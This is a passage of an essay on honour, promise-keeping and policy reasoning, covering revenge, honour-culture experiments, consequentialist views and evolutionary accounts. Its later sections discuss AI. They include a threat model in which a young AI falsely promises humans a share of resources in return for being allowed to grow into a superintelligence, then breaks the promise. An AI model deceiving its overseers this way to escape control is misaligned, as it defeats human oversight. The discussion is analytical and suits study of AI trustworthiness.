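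When policy reasoning favours keeping a promise, the promiser has already received something worth more than what he gives up by keeping it. The baker, however, would carry out his threat only after it had failed, so he would lose money and gain nothing. By Gauthier's later test, he should therefore drop the threat, but by policy reasoning he should sometimes start the price war anyway, because he might have been in the 90% of cases where the threat works.

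The rival can have a policy too. The baker does best not to threaten her if she is known to open wherever she likes regardless of threats, while she does best to stay away if he is known to start price wars whatever the cost. If both adopt unyielding policies before learning about each other's, the resulting price war ruins them both. Each can use policy reasoning to decide how to respond to the other's known policy, but it doesn't determine which of them should give way.

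### Revenge for insults

Anthropologists call a society a "culture of honour" when its men treat even small disputes as contests for reputation. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), explain the culture of the American South partly by its history of herding. A herder can lose his whole wealth to thieves, and many white southerners' ancestors came from lawless herding regions on the fringes of Britain. On the southern frontier, the law was often corrupt or too far away to help. A man who let an insult pass showed that others could take advantage of him, so revenge served as a warning.

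Whether this works depends on how many thefts the warning prevents. Let $a$ be the yearly chance that thieves rob a man who takes revenge, and $n$ the chance that they rob one who doesn't. If a theft costs him $S$ and revenge costs him $R$, being vengeful is the better policy when $a(S+R) < nS$, or

$$\frac{R}{S} < \frac{n}{a} - 1$$

If thieves rob the vengeful man in 10% of years and the other man in 50%, revenge is worth up to four times the value of the stolen animals. Once a police force has brought these chances to 10% and 11%, revenge is worth at most a tenth of their value. An insult does little harm in itself, so avenging one makes sense only if people treat a man's response to an insult as a sign of how he would respond to a theft.

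A CDT agent would accept most of this, since revenge discourages future thefts. Policy reasoning can differ from CDT when an old herder suffers his first theft a week before he sells up and leaves. If thieves had spared him for years because they could tell that he would hit back, he has already had the benefit, much like the hitchhiker in town, and policy reasoning may require him to take revenge even though it can no longer do him any good.

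The calculation changes if revenge provokes revenge. Suppose each act of revenge costs the herder twice the value of the stolen animals, whether he commits it or suffers it, and each side retaliates against the other's acts with probability $f$. The feud then lasts $1/(1-f)$ acts on average. If $f$ is 0.5, it averages two acts and costs him four times the value of the animals, which is the limit in the example. If $f$ is 0.9, it averages ten acts and costs him twenty times their value. People who share his code of honour are the most likely to retaliate, and neither side can stop first without looking weak. A reputation for revenge may therefore protect a man from cautious outsiders but ruin him in a quarrel with neighbours who live by the same code.

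Cohen and colleagues report that about half of American homicides with a known cause seem to start with an argument or conflict, often over something trivial. They quote a Dallas detective who had handled killings that began over a ten-cent record on a jukebox and a one-dollar gambling debt.

### The hallway experiments

Cohen and colleagues tested whether these norms survive among people who don't herd animals by insulting some students at the University of Michigan. The students were all white men, and those who had lived in the South for at least six years counted as southerners. As a student walked down a narrow hallway, a man working for the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Other students walked down the hallway undisturbed.

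In the first experiment, 83 students finished a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. Among insulted southerners, 75% wrote an ending in which the fiancé hurt or threatened the man, compared with 20% of the other southerners. Among northerners, 41% of those insulted and 55% of the others did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 173 students, testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in the other groups. Cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in the others.

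The third experiment, with 148 students, tested behaviour. A man who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds walked straight at each student where only one could pass. Insulted southerners gave way at an average distance of 37 inches, and southerners who had not been insulted at 108. Northerners gave way at 59 inches if insulted and 75 if not. The southerners who had not been insulted were the most deferential group, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that southern politeness may be a way of avoiding conflict. If so, this politeness is a benefit that the argument from deterrence would predict.

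The evidence is weaker than it first looks. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) judges only the giving-way result statistically clear and reports no known attempts to replicate the experiments. Several other measures showed no effect, including how large an electric shock students agreed to take. This judgement may be slightly too harsh on the story endings, where southerners and northerners also differed clearly in their reactions to the insult, but each group in that experiment had only about twenty students.

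If the results hold up, they suggest that the impulse isn't closely tied to deterrence. The large man in the hallway hadn't insulted anybody, so standing up to him couldn't punish the man who had. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that students would react more strongly to insults in front of witnesses, because only those could damage a reputation, but they didn't find this effect. They attribute this to the witnesses being strangers the students would never see again. That may be right, but if the point of responding was deterrence, a student had little reason to respond to an insult in front of such people at all.

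They suggest that the norm has outlived the conditions that produced it because southerners now expect it of each other as part of being a man. Unlike northerners, southerners who had been insulted in public thought the witness would see them as less manly, though they didn't rate themselves any lower. A man whose friends would despise him for backing down has a selfish reason to stand his ground, even if there are no cattle thieves to deter. But his friends' contempt is what makes revenge worthwhile, and everyone might be better off if they all stopped feeling it.

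### When the feeling is reliable

Honour agrees with policy reasoning most reliably when someone has already helped the promiser because of how they judged her character, and the help was worth much more than what she promised in return. The hitchhiker's promise meets both conditions. The ladder promise fails the second because the help was worth too little, and the island promise may fail the first because the dying man would have trusted anyone.

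The feeling doesn't seem to depend much on either condition. It usually comes from having given one's word or suffered an insult, and these are only rough signs that the conditions hold. A promise is the better sign, because people often make promises to get something the other person could refuse, whereas an insult may come from a drunk who has made no prediction about his victim.

Mistakes about promises also tend to be smaller. A promise normally specifies what the promiser owes, so the woman with the ladder can lose at most $2,000 worth of work. Nobody sets a limit on revenge beforehand, and the losses can keep growing if the other side also feels bound by honour to retaliate.

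## Should one follow the feeling or work out each case?

An honourable person pays the driver who rescued her, and she also keeps her promise to paint a house in return for borrowing a ladder. Policy reasoning supports paying the driver but usually doesn't support painting the house. Someone who understood the difference could in principle do the first and not the second. But she would have to judge each case when she stood to gain from a wrong answer, and other people might trust her less for deliberating at all.

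### Mistakes in one's own favour

Yudkowsky, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), defends rules that people should follow even when breaking them seems right. One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because if the murder seems right, it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. He doesn't deny that exceptions exist. They are like winning lottery tickets, in that nobody has good grounds for thinking that a particular ticket will win.

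Suppose a woman makes 100 promises and should break 5 of them. She works out every case and spots all 5, but she also talks herself into breaking 19 of the others. When she concludes that she should break a promise, she is right only 5 times in 24. If each wrong breach does as much harm as each right one prevents, she would do better to keep all 100 promises. If she made only 2 such mistakes, she would do better to keep working out each case.

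Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect many mistakes. He thinks people run on "corrupted hardware", so they tend to believe that whatever suits them serves the greater good. He also warns against "black-swan bets", which occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. For example, breaking a small promise might save someone $50 but carry a 1 in 500 chance of ending a friendship worth $40,000 to her. That risk costs her $80 on average. Yet she could break a hundred such promises and still have an 82% chance of keeping all her friends, so she would probably conclude from experience that breaking them was safe.

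She could try to include both problems in the calculation. Yudkowsky answers that her reasoning about her own bias may be biased too, and that she should decide whether she is cleverer than her principles before she is tempted. She could still reduce the harm from a moderate bias by deciding in advance to break a promise only if the gain looked at least five times as large as the loss. But this is also a rule, and she would have to stick to it when the gain looked four times as large.

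As evidence of bias, Yudkowsky says that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always argue for more lenient rules. This is only his impression, and people who want to be stricter have less need to argue with anyone about it. The online workers in Woike and Kanngiesser's third study also behaved better than he might expect, since they seem to have used a private excuse mostly when it was true. But that excuse depended on whether two digits matched, which is much harder to deceive oneself about than whether a friend will mind.

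Yudkowsky doesn't treat even his own example as absolute. Before Haukelid's team sank the ferry, a watchman found them on board. Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to ignore them. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. Although this put at risk an innocent man who had just helped him, Yudkowsky says he can't criticise the decision. He also doubts whether he can endorse rules that hold regardless of what a person knows or believes.

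The argument from bias can support honour even when nobody has predicted what the promiser will do. Under policy reasoning, the survivor on the desert island may keep all the dead man's savings if he would have told anyone where they were. But only she can judge whether he would have, and she gets his daughter's half if she decides that he would.

### How people judge those who calculate

Calculating can also put off the people whose trust she needs. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, players chose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating before deciding. In the other, the experimenters timed how long players considered the cost. Players were more likely to cooperate without calculating when other people could see how they decided. Observers placed more trust in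 players who cooperated without calculating, and those players were in fact more trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people cooperate this way to signal that others can trust them, and not merely to save mental effort.

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found across five studies that participants preferred people who refused to kill one person to save several others, and trusted them more in economic games. In a release carried by Newswise, Pizarro suggested that moral rules of this kind appeal to people because they emphasise respect for what others want, rather than because of strictness for its own sake. Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets replicated the main finding in 2017. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) pointed out that earlier research had used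 a limited set of dilemmas, and found that the preference doesn't always hold.

Rule-followers do not always deserve the extra trust they receive. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018), Capraro, Sippel and colleagues had participants play a trust game for real money. According to their 2019 correction, participants sent an average of 69.2% of their money to people who had refused to sacrifice someone in a dilemma, and 57.7% to people who had approved of the sacrifice. Those who had refused were no more trustworthy in returning money. In that experiment, someone could have gained trust just by expressing the popular opinion. A person's view about killing one person to save others may also reveal little about whether they keep promises.

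Honesty is closer to promise-keeping. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues used a game in which a player reports how a coin landed, and the report decides whether a partner gains or loses a dollar. The truth is equally likely to help or hurt the partner, and the player can check which before reporting. In one study, 450 observers rated players' morality on a seven-point scale, giving 5.48 to players who told the truth without checking and 4.68 to players who checked first.

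Observers seem to have feared that someone who looked would tell harmful lies. When a player looked and learned that the truth would help the partner, they put the chance of a lie at 25% on average. Jensen and colleagues gave 78 real players that choice, and only one lied. So a person who calculates may lose trust that she deserves. But these players had no money of their own at stake. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise usually has, so observers have more reason to worry about her.

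In the formula for promises, an honourable person who visibly works out each case may have a lower $k$ than one who doesn't, even if both keep every promise. This gives her a reason to stop only if other people can tell that she does it.

### What calculation can and can't justify

A person who knows why a rule is useful may also see when that reason doesn't apply. If promises matter because others rely on them, it seems pointless to keep one that nobody relies on. Consequentialists have long argued about such cases, although they count everyone's good and not only the promiser's. Liberman's *Consequentialism and Promises* (2020) surveys their attempts to explain why people should keep their word.

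Many consequentialists start from the expectations a promise creates. If a woman promises a friend a lift to the airport, he won't book a taxi and can stop worrying about how to get there. This account explains why a promise has to reach the other person to bind anyone, and why some promises matter more than others. It has trouble explaining why people should keep promises to the dying, or promises they could break without anyone finding out.

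W. D. Ross made a more general objection in 1930. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person produces 1,000 units of good and breaking it produces 1,001 for somebody else. These totals already include the indirect effects that defenders of consequentialism often point to, such as damage to trust, to the practice of promising and to the promiser's own habits. Ross thought that so small a difference couldn't justify breaking the promise.

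Liberman tries to make the objection more concrete. Two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, are stuck for hours in a plane on the tarmac, and Alyssa promises him she will post a one-star review of the airline. He will never know whether she does. One more bad review won't affect the airline, and she already breaks casual promises so often that breaking another won't change her habits. Writing the review would take a few minutes and remind her of a bad day. Liberman thinks Alyssa still has at least a weak obligation to write it, and a consequentialist who counts only effects can't explain why. But Liberman grants that people's intuitions may be unclear when so little is at stake, and that committed consequentialists probably won't share her intuition.

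The consequentialist Alastair Norcross discusses a man called John who promises his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers to buy it, and selling would do more good. Norcross suggests that if John could bring himself to sell, he would be less committed to keeping promises in general and might do less good over his life. John's commitment would then be worth having even though returning the statue is the wrong act. Parfit takes a similar view of the hitchhiker, but considers her own good rather than everyone's.

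Rule consequentialists try to justify the act as well. John Rawls argued in 1955 that good results justify the practice of promising, but that the practice doesn't let people break a particular promise on the same grounds. Brad Hooker judges acts by the set of rules that would have the best expected results if almost everybody absorbed them. He argues that these rules wouldn't let people break promises whenever keeping them did no good, because promisers would too easily persuade themselves that it did none, and nobody would feel secure.

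Liberman objects that if self-deception is a reason to forbid exceptions for useless promises, it also seems to be a reason to forbid exceptions that almost everyone accepts. People who want to escape a promise can also persuade themselves that someone misled them or that they have a more important duty. She suggests that Hooker might rely on other people to judge excuses and blame those who misuse them. That would work better for some excuses than others, since neighbours can usually see that a house is on fire but can't easily see that a promise has become pointless.

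The same objection applies to anyone who uses Yudkowsky's argument to defend honour. Bias is a good reason to distrust an excuse that is convenient and hard to check, but a much weaker reason to ignore an obvious emergency.

### Integrity as a means

Some consequentialists accept that they shouldn't calculate about promises and want to become people who don't. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two excellent surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob wouldn't either, but only because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew as their surgeon, because Bob might one day conclude, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would find out. The post therefore recommends that Bob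 acquire a real aversion to murder, if he can, and applies the same reasoning to lying.

Christiano's rule seems to offer Bob an easier solution. If he pretends that everyone knows what kind of person he is, he can't benefit from a murder that nobody would discover. The post says this might work, but adds that people may still be suspicious of someone who values integrity only for its results, since he might later find an argument for making an exception. Christiano gives them some reason to be suspicious, because he sets his rule aside in unusual cases and a patient can't check which cases Bob would consider unusual.

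This suspicion is reasonable, but Bob may not be able to act on the advice. One commenter compared the advice to Pascal's wager, since seeing that a belief would be useful doesn't make anyone believe it. The post says little about how to follow the advice beyond giving in to common moral intuitions. Another commenter asked why Bob wouldn't just pretend. A reader replied that people discuss their moral views openly and can read each other well enough to get at least weak evidence of sincerity. Another commenter thought that anger might be such evidence, because someone who hates lying reacts differently from someone who has reasoned that it is harmful. But a consequentialist who cares about the victims may be just as angry.

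The advice also works best if the change is almost irreversible, since a person who could undo it for a good enough reason would be much like the old Bob. But that makes mistakes more harmful. The post accepts that whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much trust a person would gain and how often the constraint would stop them doing what is best.

Liberman reports Philip Pettit's suggestion that consequentialists could count promise-keeping as good in itself. Peter Railton objects that consequentialists are supposed to explain morality in terms of non-moral goods, such as pleasure and friendship, and that the value of promise-keeping is already moral because it consists in things like integrity and loyalty. Bob needn't settle this to become more trustworthy. Like most honourable people, he can come to care about keeping his word without a theory that lists it among the basic goods.

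### Calculating before the promise and not after

A compromise is to calculate when making a promise and then keep it without calculating again. Rawls's view is similar, because it lets people argue about what the rules of promising should be, but not reopen the argument each time a promise becomes inconvenient. This compromise wouldn't remove all bias, since a person who wants a favour today may underestimate what she will owe for it next month. But she will usually suffer the consequences of that mistake herself, which gives her a reason to be more careful next time.

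Suppose a woman promises on Monday to drive a friend to the airport at five on Friday morning. She expects the drive to be about $20 worth of trouble for her and to save him a $60 taxi, and she knows he would do the same for her. On Thursday evening, her employer offers her $150 to work an early shift. She should refuse, because she could have foreseen that something better might turn up, and her friend wanted a promise partly to protect himself against this.

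If her son breaks his arm that evening, she should take him to hospital. Almost anyone would say the promise was never meant to cover this. So before she can follow the rule against recalculating, she has to judge what the promise covered, and that judgement can be biased too. It helps to ask what she and her friend would have agreed on Monday if they had thought of the problem, rather than what would be best for her on Thursday. This is policy reasoning applied to a promise she actually made.

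The hardest case is when she wakes at four with a headache and thinks she may be ill. If she is ill, driving will cost her $100 worth of misery to save her friend $60, so they would lose $40 between them. If she is only tired, staying in bed will save her $20 and cost him $60, and they would again lose $40. An exception for illness therefore benefits them only if real illness is more common than illness she invents or imagines. Nobody can check a headache the way an X-ray can confirm a boy's broken arm, and she may not be sure herself whether she is ill.

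Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, study this problem with a mathematical model. People decide whether to contribute to a shared project, knowing that others will use their choice to decide whether to trust them. For some, hardship makes the burden of contributing greater than the benefit to the group. Under a flexible norm, others forgive anyone who doesn't contribute but appears to have faced hardship, while under a rigid norm they forgive nobody.

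Let contributing on an ordinary day cost $\gamma$, let the next person's trust be worth $b$ (in this model, the value of being trusted and not a probability), and let a false excuse succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. A person contributes on an ordinary day if the weight she gives to the next round, relative to the present one, is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{b} \text{ under the rigid norm, and } \frac{\gamma}{(1-\varepsilon)b} \text{ under the flexible one.}$$

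If $\gamma$ is 0.5, $b$ is 2 and false excuses succeed 40% of the time, these thresholds are 25% and about 42%. People between the two thresholds contribute if nobody accepts excuses and make one up if somebody might accept it. The rigid norm prevents these false excuses, but it also pushes the most patient people to contribute when they really are in trouble. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict flexible rules among friends and family, and for hardships that others can see, and rigid rules among strangers. They haven't tested this with new data, but it fits the airport case well. A close friend can accept the headache as an excuse, whereas a taxi firm might reasonably refuse it from its drivers.

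People can also agree on exceptions beforehand. In another of Jensen and colleagues' studies, with 770 participants, observers again rated players lower if they looked at the consequences before reporting the coin (4.69, against 5.41 for those who told the truth without looking). But observers gave 5.34 to players who looked after committing in advance to whichever report would help their partner, the same rating as players in the matching group who told the truth without looking. More participants failed the comprehension checks in the advance-commitment version, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive. Still, the result suggests that "I'll drive you unless I'm ill" needn't make the woman seem less trustworthy than an unconditional promise would.

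If they agreed on nothing, she can telephone him. He may prefer a taxi to a driver with a headache, and he can release her from the promise. He also has no reason to exaggerate how ill she is. The survivor on the island can't ask the man who trusted her, so she should make an exception only if she is confident he would have agreed to it.

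## Is honour a general feature of good reasoning or an accident of human evolution?

A woman who wonders whether a headache excuses her from driving a friend to the airport already cares about keeping her word. A mind that didn't care about this would need another reason to keep promises. If honour approximates sound reasoning, capable minds with very different histories should arrive at something like it. But honour may instead be an accident of human evolution, in which case people are partly lucky when it agrees with policy reasoning.

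### A conscience that shows

The economist Robert Frank thinks a conscience benefits its owner because other people can see it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observes that a blush may embarrass a liar, but that being known to blush is a great advantage in dealings that require trust. The tastes that emerge in his model help people commit to acts that will later seem unattractive. Parfit's traveller can't hide his intentions either, but this puts him at a disadvantage because his face reveals that he won't pay.

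Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) applies the idea to emotions in general. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt stops people from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when punishment isn't worth the trouble.

In this theory, guilt has two effects, and only the second resembles policy reasoning. The first is to counteract impatience. Suppose a trader can gain $50 by cheating a customer today, but will lose $100 of business next year. If he is so impatient that next year's $100 feels like $40, he will cheat unless guilt feels like losing at least another $10. A more patient trader would stay honest for purely causal reasons. The second effect is to make people visibly trustworthy, so they get offers that an obvious cheat wouldn't. This is the hitchhiker's situation, where the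 benefit comes before the payment.

On Frank's account, an honest person keeps her word because she would feel guilty otherwise, not because she has compared policies. This makes honour a value, as in one of Barta's two explanations of why the traveller pays. But she has this value because people who visibly had it did better than people who didn't. Natural selection could thus lead people who have never reasoned about policies to act roughly as such reasoning recommends.

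*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory amounts to a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation, and that critics have devastated that idea. The objection seems weaker against the simple version of Frank's theory. Parfit denied that a disposition's usefulness is enough to make acting on it rational. Frank could agree and still be right about why people have consciences. But his theory does share one problem with Gauthier's, since both need honest people to recognise each other well enough to avoid the cheats.

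Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake, since people would stop relying on them as signals if they were easy to copy. Collins isn't fully convinced, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, defend a theory like Frank's but see the same difficulty. Once committed people are common, someone who only seems committed has an advantage if others judge imperfectly. They suggest setting this problem aside and looking at how people behave. That is a sensible way to do research, but it postpones the problem that matters most here, since in experiments strangers read each other only slightly better than chance.

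Even if the signals work, honesty needn't become universal. Suppose a joint venture earns a woman $40 with an honest partner and loses her $60 with a cheat, and she can find out which he is for $6. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of possible partners are cheats. Cheats prosper while they are rarer than that, because nobody checks, but once they are more common, people check and the cheats find no partners. So the population keeps both honest people and cheats, as Frank argued it could.

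### A general distaste for cheating

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different account in the online supplement to their 2025 book, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The benefits of a good reputation are distant, and natural selection has difficulty producing genes that make people keep promises only when their reputation is at stake. Humans more easily evolved an instinctive distaste for lying and cheating. As a side effect, people keep some promises that bring them nothing.

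Honour can be compared with curiosity. Any capable mind will sometimes need to go out of its way to learn new things, but it needn't enjoy murder mysteries. Similarly, a mind could get the benefits of keeping promises without having anything like human honour.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on historical evidence. The anthropologist Donald Brown includes promises in his list of features found in all or nearly all cultures, but keeping deals with strangers and foreigners isn't universal. Europeans, for example, broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Some people have also chosen death over dishonour, which does nothing for their reproductive success, but this is weak evidence because a disposition can kill a few of its owners and still help the rest enough to spread. The treaties are better evidence that honour often depends on who the other party is,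 though Yudkowsky and Soares add that many rulers generously rewarded their foreign supporters.

Akdeniz and Van Veelen doubt that people keep faith with strangers only because their ancestors rarely met anyone just once. Natural selection could have produced the simple strategy of cheating at the first meeting and starting to cooperate only if there is a second. In experiments, people also distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that aren't. And chances to do someone a very large favour may be so rare that even a neighbour is unlikely to repay one.

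These objections weaken the shortcut account but do not refute it. Cheating first would work badly if victims never came back. Participants in the experiments also knew how likely another round was, and a person may feel just as guilty about cheating someone even when she knows they will never meet again.

### Promises that nobody will hear about

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives an everyday example of the puzzle. Many people tip a waiter abroad, in a restaurant they will never visit again, when nobody they know is watching. Both accounts can explain this and predict that people will often keep an unobserved promise to someone they will never meet again. On the shortcut account, the feeling evolved for dealings with people one would meet again, but it persists in other dealings. On Frank's account, the feeling can't switch off easily, because others would have little reason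 to trust someone whose conscience disappeared whenever she was alone.

Frank's account requires strangers to see some sign of a person's conscience before she makes a promise, and to treat her better because of it. The shortcut account doesn't, since a conscience nobody can see could still earn her a good reputation over the years. If people could never judge strangers better than chance, the shortcut account could still be true, but the part of Frank's theory that resembles policy reasoning would be false. The experiments in which people talked for half an hour before predicting each other's choices therefore support his theory, though only modestly.

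Frank's account also gives some reason to expect honour in other species like ours. Akdeniz and Van Veelen point out that human hunter-gatherers are about as closely related within their groups as chimpanzees or gorillas are, and don't meet each other more often. They think humans differ because humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, so one person often has to act before another. In one of their examples, a player can entrust €3 to a partner, and the money doubles when she sends it. If the partner will return €4, she ends up with €4 and the partner with €2. If she expects nothing back, she keeps her €3 and the partner gets nothing.

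People may have faced such problems long before anyone made a formal promise. The article *Commitment* argues that commitment explains how groups of humans kept hunting together as early as two million years ago. Other intelligent creatures that hunted or traded in groups might have evolved a conscience for similar reasons.

But the same reasons can produce less attractive traits. Akdeniz and Van Veelen also describe a game in which one player proposes how to split €4 and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. A player who would angrily reject anything below €2 does better than one who would accept €1, if the proposer knows this. Her anger gets her a larger share without increasing the total. So creatures who evolved to make credible commitments might be as vengeful as they are honest.

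### Decision theories under natural selection

Another question is whether selection would favour policy reasoning itself. Topper has followers of functional decision theory (FDT) compete with followers of other theories in an evolutionary environment. Topper also finds that FDT performs well on classical problems in game theory, and argues from this that FDT's potential for superiority is robust. Like Preston Greene, Topper judges a theory by how well it serves those who follow it.

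How well FDT does under selection depends on what agents know about each other, as a simple example shows. Suppose each agent meets one other agent at random, and each can help the other. An agent that helps loses 1 point and the other agent gains 4. Some agents follow FDT, and the rest follow causal decision theory (CDT) and so never help. If the FDT agents can recognise each other, they help only their own kind and each gain 3 points when two of them meet. The CDT agents gain nothing, so FDT spreads.

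If agents can't tell who follows which theory, an FDT agent reasons that all the other FDT agents will choose as she does. Helping is then worthwhile if FDT agents make up more than a quarter of the population. If they make up half, they each gain 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average, compared with nothing if none of them helped. But the CDT agents receive the same help without giving any, so they gain 2. The CDT agents multiply until only a quarter of the population follows FDT, and after that nobody helps anyone.

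In this example, each FDT agent makes the best choice available by her own theory, but the theory still becomes less common. So even if policy reasoning is correct, we shouldn't expect evolution to produce it wherever it produces intelligence. Policy reasoning needs conditions in which agents can recognise how others reason, and Frank's account depends on the same conditions.

### Deals with a more capable mind

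An artificial mind is a useful test case because it need not have evolved in a group of near equals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that doesn't care about people but that people could still shut down. The AI promises people a share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break its promise, because it probably wouldn't value honour for its own sake and would have no practical reason to keep it.

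Yudkowsky and Soares compare the people in this story to a woman buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one is worth nothing, so if she can't tell them apart, buying makes sense only if more than 80% of the cars work. But a clever salesman who notices that she can't tell will bring out a broken one, even if he would have sold a working car to a mechanic. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to behave like this salesman. It would keep bargains with those who can distinguish promise-keepers from promise-breakers, but people can't look at a young AI and work out how it will reason once it has matured.

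In the formula for promises, $k$ equals $b$, because people would have released the AI whatever it was going to do. A sincere AI couldn't solve this by making a binding commitment, since people couldn't tell the commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. A superintelligence also might not feel bound even by sincere promises it made earlier, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

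Two machines that could read each other's code would be better placed. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform, while a lone informer serves one. On the standard analysis, both inform. But researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work studied programs that can read each other's code, and in 2014 described one, FairBot, that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

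Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states, roughly, that if one can prove "this statement is true if it has a proof", then one can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages.

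FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody. A later program, PrudentBot, exploits some of these unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with more careful programs that provably cooperate with it. Against a program it exploits, PrudentBot would serve one year, while FairBot would serve two. Policy reasoning favours PrudentBot's conduct here, since the other program would stay silent anyway. An honourable person who had promised to stay silent would behave more like FairBot.

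These results describe simplified programs, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to rely on proofs. Still, the results show how selfish minds could make reliable bargains without anything like honour, and why such minds might exclude from their deals anyone who can't read them.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ChatGPT is sentient, but they still object to users who promised it $2,000 for a better answer and never meant to pay. They evidently think honour is worth keeping even if humans have it by accident, and they don't conclude that people should behave like PrudentBot.

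### Honesty plus the ability to commit

In *Honorable AI*, Kaarel (2025) thinks honour could arise fairly naturally in minds very unlike ours. Kaarel proposes finding an AI of roughly human ability that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. People would ask it to prevent all other attempts to build such AI for 1,000 years, in return for half the universe. Kaarel concedes in the comments that this is "a silly plan", but knows of no better one that involves building an AI of this kind.

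The argument starts with a mind that never lies and can commit itself to a future action by changing itself. Someone offers it a deal that it prefers to no deal. Since it can truthfully say yes only if it will do its part, it commits itself to doing so, accepts the deal and later keeps its word.

This explains how an honest mind could come to keep promises, but it assumes the honesty. A dishonest mind would also say yes, and would get the same deal from anyone who couldn't tell the difference. We still need to explain why a capable mind would refuse to lie to people who can't catch it.

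Kaarel answers that a mind does best to announce that it will be honourable even to those who can't read it, and to mean it. Being able to announce this gets it more offers. If the announcement were false, the mind would have to mislead its own associates about its policies, and they would find it harder to think and plan together.

Suppose a mind could gain $4,000 a year by cheating outsiders, but would lose $5,000 worth of joint work by deceiving its associates about it. Then it should be honourable to everyone. But if its associates know about the cheating and don't mind, it doesn't lose the joint work. Kaarel admits that a mind might sometimes be able to stay honest within its own community while lying to others without suffering for it. The broken treaties suggest that human groups have often done this.

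Kaarel also changes the hitchhiker story so that the driver stays out of sight and listens through a long-range microphone while the traveller talks to himself about what he would do. In the AI plan, people would similarly read the private discussions of simulated societies that don't know anyone is watching. These listeners can predict behaviour without reading minds, so $k$ is greater than $b$ and policy reasoning favours keeping the promise. That makes the plan more coherent, but it doesn't show why anyone should be honourable to a person who really can't predict them. Kaarel accepts that AIs who suspected an audience would have a reason to fake honour.

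The claim that honour is natural is modest. Kaarel estimates at least a one in ten billion chance that a random creature of human-level ability, from a random planet where such creatures had evolved, would be honourable enough. Kaarel thinks it much less likely that the creature would share human values. But Kaarel guesses that fewer than 100,000 living people would qualify, perhaps fewer than 100, and doubts being able to make the promise without years of practice. So even if Kaarel is right, most capable minds wouldn't develop honour this strong.

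### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated the essay with Kaarel in comments and messages, thinks a different rule is more natural because it is more advantageous. Under this rule, a mind would be honest with those who can tell whether it is honest, and dishonest with everyone else. He suspects, for example, that if baby-eating aliens wanted a promise from him and he could certainly trick them, he should.

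He thinks practical honour is much easier among minds of similar ability that closely resemble each other. Such minds might sincerely tell each other that they would be honourable to anyone, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat something very different. He generally keeps his own commitments to people, and thinks this is because of his values and has little to do with decision theory. He once went back on a major commitment after thinking it over, but believes the people he would want to cooperate with would still deal with him if they knew enough about it.

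Benson-Tilsen then asked whether Kaarel would still keep a promise to give a solar system to an AI that wants only paperclips, after realising that Kaarel would lose nothing by breaking it and that no reasonable agent would object. Kaarel suggested that people can commit themselves by changing what they care about, as someone might when committing to take over the family business. Benson-Tilsen called this beautiful and important, but considered it a human thing that might also appear in other social creatures.

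The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. Kaarel's best answer to the hard case is that a mind can come to value keeping its promise, and Kaarel doesn't mind whether honour comes from values, decision theory or limited intelligence. But values differ between minds much more than the rules of sound reasoning should. If honour towards those who can't predict us depends on values, we have little reason to expect it in every capable mind.

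### What evidence would separate these views

Today's chatbots are poor evidence on this question, because they learn from human writing and their developers train them to talk like decent people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but expect the habit to fail in a superintelligence. A more informative test would be to study AIs that had learned to bargain with each other without human examples, and to vary their partners. The table shows roughly what each view implies for promises that an AI would gain by breaking.

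| View | Partner can verify its reasoning | Similar partner who can't | Very different partner who can't |
|---|---|---|---|
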